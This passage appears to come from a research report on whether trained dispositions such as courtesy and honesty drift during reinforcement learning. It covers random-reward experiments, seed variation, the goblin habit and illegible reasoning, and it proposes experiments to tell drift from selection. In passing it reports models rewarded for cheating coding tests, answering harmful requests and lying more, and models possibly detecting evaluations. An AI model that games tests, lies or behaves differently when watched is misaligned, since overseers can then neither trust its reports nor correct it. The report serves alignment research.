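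Accuracy also varied more than the credit correctness received by chance would predict. The speed of learning with correct rewards gives a rough estimate of η = 0.07 for correctness in these runs. With that value, the random-walk formula predicts a spread of about 3 points for the later checkpoint, but the observed spread was 16 to 21 points. Accuracy probably changed mostly because other traits changed, including how the model ends and formats its answers.

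### A habit that coin flips eroded

Marking the final answer is the formatting trait that most closely shows how random rewards affect an ordinary habit. The instructions asked for the final answer on a line that begins with four hash signs. Before training, 93.5% of the later checkpoint's responses contained that marker or a box around the answer. After 500 updates, the average had fallen to 51.8% in runs trained on the earlier checkpoint's responses and 47.4% in runs trained on the later checkpoint's own responses.

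The single-logit model doesn't predict so large a fall. A symmetric random walk that starts at 93.5% has an average near 50% only if its spread is enormous. More likely, many different changes to the language model disrupt the marker and few restore it. Testing also exaggerates the effect. The language model always wrote its most probable next token in tests, so a modest fall in the marker's probability can remove it from a response.

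Five separate runs started from the same checkpoint and received correct rewards for 50 steps, then coin-flip rewards for 450 steps, with groups of eight rollouts. Two runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% accuracy by step 100 but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%. Another ended at 90.5%, so the noise didn't always destroy what the model had learned.

### Training prompts and unrelated behaviour

Mao and colleagues also changed the training prompts but kept the same arithmetic test. The checkpoint from the end of mid-training started at 20.5%.

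| Training prompts, with random rewards | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Highest | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions, with the maths instruction | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens, with the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
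| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the original problems, 25 of the 32 runs got worse and six improved. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 experiments, before correcting for the study's many comparisons. This suggests that noise tends to damage an ability that depends on many things going right, even though each push is equally likely to go either way.

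When the model trained on random tokens alone, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every test in all 32 runs. Training still moved the adapter's weights about as far as it did with the maths instruction, but apparently in directions that hardly affect arithmetic. Accuracy moved by an average of 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it. This difference is Mao and colleagues' most robust finding, and it remains significant after correction for all 290 of their exploratory tests. The random tokens also differed slightly between the two conditions, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

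Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly over eight seeds, ending between 0% and 91.5% with the instruction and between 43% and 51% without it. Llama-3.1-8B was less well protected, and two of its eight runs without the instruction fell by more than ten points. Clay and colleagues (2026), whose results Mao and colleagues summarise, found a related pattern with meaningful prompts, in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics but brought little improvement on the MATH test when it trained on everyday conversations.

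Chance correlations therefore mainly change behaviour that the training prompts bring out. A disposition that appears only in conversations with distressed users may change little during noisy training on programming, though some changes did carry over in the Llama runs.

### From coin flips to ordinary training

These experiments measured accuracy and, in a few cases, entropy or answer format, but not courtesy, honesty or concern for people. The spread in accuracy is a poor guide to the spread in courtesy, because accuracy can collapse if any step of a solution fails, whereas a courteous line may need only one consistent tendency.

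The conditions in the OLMo-2 runs were also unusually noisy. With the same η, a trait present in 50% of responses would spread more than twice as far over 500 updates on four responses each as over 10,000 updates on 512 responses each. Chen and colleagues found more variation between seeds when they reduced their groups from 16 to 8, as the formula predicts. Mao and colleagues got mixed results. Five of 15 runs gained more than ten points with groups of four, and none of 15 did with groups of eight. In an earlier search over 1,224 runs, however, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.4% and 10.9%.

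Coin-flip rewards also keep nearly every group mixed for the whole run. Over the same number of steps, they would give an irrelevant trait a spread about 1.6 times as wide as in the run that *EP-GRPO* recorded, where most groups were unanimous.

Unlike coin flips, informative rewards can also correct some of the damage. If chance made a model worse at arithmetic, rewards for correct answers would push its accuracy back up. They would not restore a missing answer marker unless the grader required one.

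## Whether dispositions wear away: arguments, evidence and tests

Rewards assigned by coin flip can ruin a model's arithmetic, but no one has comparably shown that chance credit in ordinary training wears away courtesy, honesty or concern for people. The reasons to expect this are a few arguments about how training works, and the evidence comes mostly from experiments designed to answer other questions.

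### The case for erosion

If the reward ignores how an assistant treats people, it does not restore the assistant's manners after chance updates weaken them. Many training recipes also lack a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and runs are long enough for these updates to add up.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a formal version of this premise for reasoning text. When reward depends only on the final answer, a sequence of checkpoints can move arbitrarily far from human language, measured by KL divergence, without expected reward ever falling. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed body of text can't drift arbitrarily far without raising the loss, because the loss is higher for a model that produces text unlike the training examples. The theorem shows that such drift is possible under this kind of reward but doesn't give its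 probability.

Another argument that dispositions wear away is that a good one may depend on many habits all staying in place. Concern for people, for example, might depend on noticing distress, asking before assuming and admitting uncertainty, among other habits. Suppose it needs 20 habits, each with its own logit, and fails if any one of them moves by more than half a logit. With the spread of 0.22 logits calculated earlier for 10,000 steps, a single habit has a 98% chance of staying within that range, but the chance that all 20 do is only 62%. With 100 habits, it is 9%.

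Undirected pushes can therefore have a directed effect on average. If every habit starts at its best value, any movement makes the disposition worse. For small movements $d_i$ in k habits, the loss is roughly proportional to the sum of their squares, so with some constant c the expected loss is

$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}[d_i^2] = \frac{c\,k}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta^2\,n\,p(1-p)}{N}$$

The expected loss doubles when the number of steps n doubles, and falls to a quarter when each batch has four times as many rollouts. Most of Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs on arithmetic got worse, which is consistent with an expected loss.

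The damage might also be invisible during training. Geodesic illustrates this with a simulated policy that mixes three patterns of thought, one ineffective, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeed equally often on the training tasks, but only the aligned one behaves well elsewhere. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures had indistinguishable learning curves, yet only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside the training tasks. The simulation followed the exact gradient, so the starting mixture determined the outcome. If the two patterns started out equally common and the trainer used finite batches, chance would determine which one prevailed.

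### The case against

The small-target argument is weaker if the disposition doesn't start at its best. A model that is too quick to reassure people, for example, might improve if chance makes it more hesitant. For a trait that can get better or worse, chance is as likely to strengthen it as to weaken it. The assumption that one failed habit ruins the whole disposition is also strict, since a person can be considerate and still interrupt too often.

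Averaging protects broad dispositions as well. Suppose courtesy consists of 25 separately controlled habits, each of which starts at 50% and typically drifts by 5.5 percentage points. Some will rise while others fall, so their average will typically move by only 1.1 points.

Sullivan and Koller also cite RL's Razor, a principle proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. This gives some reason to expect that unrewarded behaviour changes little, at least when the model can already do most of what the task requires.

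The most general objection is that few traits are exactly irrelevant to reward, and over a long run even a tiny real correlation has more effect than chance. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, show how easily such correlations arise when a language model does the scoring. They trained small models with GRPO to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the same model that had been given a favourite animal. Each run was paired with another that began with the same weights and prompts but had a judge with a different favourite, and the student was never allowed to write either animal's name.

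In 18 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, text and animals, the student's preference shifted towards its own judge's animal compared with the paired run. In the clearest cases, all 16 pairs moved in the expected direction. The difference in favourite animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the scores. When Kim and Choi removed only that difference from the reward in two of the combinations, the shift disappeared.

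The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs. But the method also worked with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In six of twelve combinations, the student's preferences had shifted detectably by the last step, four towards the judge and two away from it. A developer who scores answers with a language model may therefore unintentionally select answers for their manner.

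This objection makes chance a less likely cause of erosion without making erosion less likely, since selection against a trait can erode it faster than chance would.

### Patchy dispositions

Besides eroding or staying stable, a disposition could become uneven across tasks while its average barely changes. In the earlier example, the network controls courtesy separately in ten equally common kinds of task. If each kind starts with a courtesy rate of 50%, 10,000 plain gradient steps would typically move each rate by 1.7 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the ten rates would end up about 5 points apart, while the average would move by about half a point.

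Adam could make courtesy vary much more between kinds of task. If some parameters controlled courtesy in only one kind of task, Adam would enlarge their small gradients to full-sized steps, and the courtesy rate for each kind of task would typically move by 5.5 points. The highest and lowest rates would then be about 17 points apart, although the average would still move by less than 2 points. A developer who tracked only the average would see almost no change, even though a user who always asked for the same kind of help might notice a clear change in tone.

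Measurement error can produce the same pattern. With only 100 test prompts per kind of task, each rate has an error of about 5 points, so ten identical rates would appear to span about 15 points. Real patches would reappear in a second evaluation of the same checkpoint with new responses.

### Character before and after reinforcement learning

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came close to directly testing whether a trained character lasts. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, to follow a written constitution with five rules. Three concerned gaming evaluations, harm and honesty. The other two gave the model arbitrary preferences for six listed cheeses and for America. After training, the model almost always chose a listed cheese over the alternatives and an American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did.

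Khursheed and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking a rule. In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. In the other, it practised coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. Neither reward concerned cheese or national loyalty. The preference for cheese mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened. This weakening occurred whether or not the training rewarded breaking rules, and even when it still rewarded following the constitution.

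Random drift is a poor explanation for this difference. Both preferences started near 100%, so either could fall much further than it could rise, yet only one fell often. Chance credit also has little effect on a trait that rarely varies. Perhaps further training strengthened something that competes with favouring one country, such as a habit of giving neutral answers, while nothing competed with the preference for the cheeses. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the later training, but each constitution had only one character-training run.

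Other dispositions partly survived. After training on cheatable coding tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short text tasks unlike those used in training. Training on harmful requests made gpt-oss-20b lie more on a test of honesty, but barely affected the character-trained models. However, one character-trained model lied more after training on cheatable coding tasks, and also after training on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made cheatable.

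OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a different result. It compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini: one trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, one trained on the same number about systems that behave badly, and one trained on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training. The effects of the documents tended to disappear as the evaluations became less like the documents. On realistic conversations, the two document-trained models mostly scored alike.

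Random drift shouldn't make models with different starting dispositions converge, because it would add noise to each model's score but leave the expected gap between their logits unchanged. Where training did close a gap, it more likely pushed the models towards the same behaviour. In conversation tests, alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every evaluation except one about blackmail, although the reward covered only reasoning tasks. Part of that rise could come from models detecting that they were being tested, which the researchers didn't control for. They also ran each condition only once, so they couldn't measure how much identical runs would differ.

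*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which introduced the documents, reports that later training weakened their effects but did not eliminate them. The two results are compatible if later training weakens such effects by different amounts in different models. Neither is evidence of an undirected loss.

Some unrewarded traits do get worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that reasoning training with GRPO and its variants moderately increased toxic output, even in response to harmless prompts. Toxicity rose about as much in a model trained on code as in models trained on maths. This similarity doesn't establish that the algorithm itself raises toxicity, because two independent runs would move in the same direction half the time by chance. Maths and code rewards may also favour some of the same habits, such as attempting an answer instead of refusing.

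### The goblin habit

The best-documented verbal habit to spread during training came from something that training rewarded. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" rose by 52%. One mention of a little goblin in an answer could be charming, and for months the habit didn't seem alarming.

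With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that mentions of creatures were concentrated in conversations where users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These conversations made up 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI also compared outputs with and without creature words for the same training tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher.

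If creature words had no effect on that reward, about half of the datasets should have favoured them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favouring creature words. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears because the audit looked at several reward signals and this one stood out. Still, creature words were concentrated in Nerdy conversations, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

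As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from one condition to the other. Some model-written responses were also used in later supervised fine-tuning, which taught the next model the same words. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause. It used the words even more often than GPT-5.4, although it was never released with the Nerdy personality.

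In this report's terms, the creature words spread through selection under one prompt and then through shared control under others. Chance may have influenced which words became habits. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, which could have drawn on many images, and OpenAI also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A run with a different random seed might have produced other creatures, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

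This history shows that attributing an odd habit in a trained model to drift can be a mistake. The goblins were not a harmless accident, but they looked like one for months, until a comparison of rewards for the same task showed otherwise.

### Illegible reasoning

Some reasoning models write chains of thought with strange vocabulary, clipped sentences or text that no reader can follow. Jose (2025), as summarised by Sullivan and Koller, tested 14 models on difficult science questions. Every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then returned to normal prose for its answer. DeepSeek-R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never did this, so reinforcement learning probably caused the illegible reasoning.

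Jose tested whether the strange text was useful by cutting off the reasoning of one model, QwQ, where it became illegible and making the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. But the cut also removed any later legible reasoning and left the model less text to work in, so cutting clear reasoning short would probably have caused some of the same loss.

In another test, Jose drew 100 responses from QwQ to each question and compared legibility with correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. Jose reasonably concludes that illegible reasoning isn't generally more effective than plain language.

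Even a real correlation of 0.061 between a trait and advantage during training would have a larger effect than chance after about 270 rollouts, roughly half of a 512-rollout batch. The study measured a finished model, so the correlation may have been larger, smaller or of the opposite sign while the habit was forming. An average near zero across questions could also hide positive correlations on some questions and negative ones on others.

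Chance alone is a poor explanation, because random drift should make some reasoning models clearer and others less clear, yet so many developed the same general problem. There is also no strong evidence that the strange text is useful, since responses with stranger text were not reliably more accurate. However, Guo and colleagues found, as Sullivan and Koller note, that rewarding DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language made its text more readable but somewhat reduced its performance. That could mean that mixing languages helped, or only that adding any extra reward interferes with training on the main one.

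Hitchhiking fits most of the facts. If longer or more exploratory reasoning succeeds more often, and strange text tends to appear in it, giving credit to the whole response will reinforce both. As with vestigial reasoning, the text can remain after it stops helping. Jose found that illegible text was more common late in the reasoning and on harder questions, which is partly consistent with this explanation. Chance could then determine details such as which odd words a particular model adopts.

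### Runs that differ only in their seed

Sullivan and Koller looked for such differences. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using five random seeds for reinforcement learning and five for supervised fine-tuning. Each trained model's four siblings from the other seeds then received part of its reasoning, without the question, and predicted the answer it would give.

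Llama and Gemma siblings trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than those trained on worked solutions, but the reverse was true for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller link this difference to what the models had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and gained mostly by stopping after its answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to find new behaviour. They conclude that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction.

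That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. All the supervised siblings learned from the same human-written solutions, which gave them a common style. The other siblings' reasoning was also harder for outside models to follow, by a larger margin in most comparisons. Text that is hard for any model to follow will be hard for siblings too, even if all the runs drifted the same way. A cleaner test would compare how well each run predicts answers from its own reasoning and from its siblings' reasoning, given the same amount of each. If each run had developed a private style, it would predict much better from its own reasoning.

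*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a smaller but clearer example of runs diverging. With a reward for accuracy, a behavioural measure of how faithful the model's reasoning is was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with different seeds. With a reward for faithfulness, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The accuracy-reward results vary as one would expect when a reward only loosely determines a behaviour. The faithfulness-reward results are more consistent, although three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely.

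Selection can also produce large differences between seeds. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that accepted boxed answers, then asked it to mark answers with hash signs instead. Before training, 95.45% of its responses did so. After training, that rate was 35 to 74 percentage points lower in four of five seeds and 2.5 points higher in the fifth.

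The 100% ceiling exaggerates this contrast, because a rate of 95.45% can't rise by more than 4.55 points. In logits, the changes ranged from a rise of 0.8 to a fall of 4.4. The average change is still strongly negative, as selection for the boxed format predicts. One of the five seeds moved the other way, but a single contrary run doesn't prove that chance caused the changes in the other four.

### A test that separates the causes

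A clean experiment would start several runs from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts in the same order, and change only the random numbers used to sample responses. The next table gives the predictions for plain gradient steps with constant η.

| Cause of the change | Direction across seeds | As steps increase | With four times the rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Differs | Variance grows in proportion to steps | Variance falls to a quarter |
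| Selection, including hitchhiking on a link in the starting model | Mostly the same | Average shift grows in proportion to steps | Average shift stays the same |
| Noise in a disposition that starts at its best | All get worse, through different habits | Average loss grows in proportion to steps | Average loss falls to a quarter |

The last row matters because a consistent decline isn't always caused by selection. If five runs all become less considerate, but one grows curt, another stops asking questions and a third gives false reassurance, accumulated noise could explain all five. Measuring each habit separately, as well as an overall score, would show whether the runs declined in different ways. Increasing the batch size would also help identify the cause, because it reduces the decline only if noise caused it.

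The last column is different with Adam, because a larger batch then increases the average shift from selection instead of reducing the random spread. With either optimiser, quadrupling the rollouts per step doubles the ratio of this shift to the random spread, so the ratio is safer to compare.

Evaluation needs more care than researchers usually give it. Suppose courtesy starts at 50%. Testing a checkpoint with one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives an error of

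$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}} = 1.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

With η = 0.1 and 512 rollouts per step, the expected random drift after 1,000 steps is 1.7 points. A single run isn't enough to distinguish this drift from evaluation error. Even with several runs, the test has to show that their results vary more than they would from evaluation error alone.

The following designs would each have about an 80% chance of detecting this extra variation at the usual 5% significance level.

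| Training steps per run | Test responses per checkpoint | Typical drift | Evaluation error | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.7 points | 1.6 points | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.5 points | 1.6 points | 4 |

Adding test responses takes much less compute than adding training steps. A run of 1,000 steps generates 512,000 rollouts, so another 9,000 for testing increase the total by less than 2%. But if η were 0.01, the drift after 1,000 steps would be only 0.17 points, and matching the precision of the middle row would take about a million test responses. Finding no drift would then show only that any drift was too small to measure.

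The starting checkpoint needs an especially accurate measurement. If its measured courtesy rate is 1.6 points too high by chance, every run will seem to have lost 1.6 points, which looks exactly like weak selection. Agreement between a few seeds is weak evidence, because five runs all move in the same direction by chance 6% of the time, and six runs 3% of the time.

Showing that the variance shrinks with batch size takes more runs than showing that it exists. Even with negligible evaluation error, an experiment comparing two batch sizes, one four times the other, would need about 15 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a fourfold difference in variance. A small model would be the practical place to start.

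*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows why training runs are worth repeating. It initially compared training recipes on the assumption that repeating a recipe would give the same score. But changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data, produced variation between training runs about twice as large as the sampling variation that error bars usually report. If a training method appears to erode honesty by two points, based on one run per method, the difference could easily come from the seeds.

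Control runs can measure the contribution of chance directly. In these runs, the trainer would shuffle the rewards among the responses in each group before computing advantages. Each group would keep its mix of rewards, but any correlation between a trait and reward would be due to chance. Shuffling also stops the model from learning the task, so the control is most informative over a short stretch of training, before the success rates of the control and ordinary runs diverge.

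Developers with detailed logs can look for selection even in a single run. They would label each training response for the trait and add up its covariance with advantage over all batches. Dividing the total by the standard deviation expected from chance gives

$$Z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}_t(T,A)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_t}}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance that shuffled rewards would give in batch t. If only chance was at work, Z is typically between −2 and 2. A real correlation of 0.01 over 5.12 million rollouts in mixed groups would give a Z of about 23. If someone screens 10,000 traits, though, the largest Z is likely to be about 4 by luck alone.

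OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without goblins is a simpler version of this calculation. The calculation captures only direct credit, which is its main weakness. If courtesy fell because it shares parameters with other traits, Z could be near zero, but repeated runs would still show the fall.

### Geodesic's proposed experiments

Along with its simulations of July 2026, Geodesic proposed several experiments to find out whether the same effects occur in language models.

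To test *trait persistence*, researchers would first fine-tune a model on examples that solve a task while displaying an irrelevant behaviour. The model might call bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, or express an emotion when a task is difficult. They would then train it with a reward that does not depend on the behaviour and measure how often the behaviour still occurs, repeating the experiment with different starting frequencies.

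Comparing a trait's frequency before and after training would help show how the network controls it. If the network controls the trait separately from the answer, final frequencies should scatter around the initial ones. If it treats each combination of trait and answer as a separate option, a trait that starts at 60% should tend to rise during successful training, and one that starts at 40% should tend to fall. A decline from every starting point would suggest selection against the trait. Fine-tuning examples can also link the trait to correct answers, so researchers would need to include it equally often in good and bad solutions.

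For *unoptimised behaviours*, the trait would appear only on a task not used in reinforcement learning, and the researchers would test the model on that task throughout training. This is closer to the worry about gentleness with bereaved users, a trait that programming prompts never bring out.

Geodesic also asks how final behaviour varies across runs, how much the first few steps determine it, and whether developers could discard unlucky early steps to put a run on a better path. The answer depends on whether an early lead reinforces itself. In a plain random walk it doesn't, and the position after the first tenth of the steps has a correlation of only 0.32 with the final position, so discarding bad starts would help little. If an early lead does reinforce itself, the correlation should be much higher. In Kim and Choi's 80-step runs, the outcome of an individual seed took shape between steps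 24 and 48, so a filter on the first few steps would have missed most of it.

Young, who drafted the proposals, has since published on a different question, how to confine misaligned behaviour to a special mode in a 120-billion-parameter model. The closest experiments so far come from other groups and cover only parts of the plan. Khursheed and colleagues followed arbitrary preferences through further training, but didn't vary how common the preferences were at the start. Sullivan and Koller used several seeds, but measured how readable the reasoning was instead of tracking one chosen trait. An experiment that combined the two approaches, with a harmless trait such as the courteous line, would need only a small model and a reward computed by running the code.
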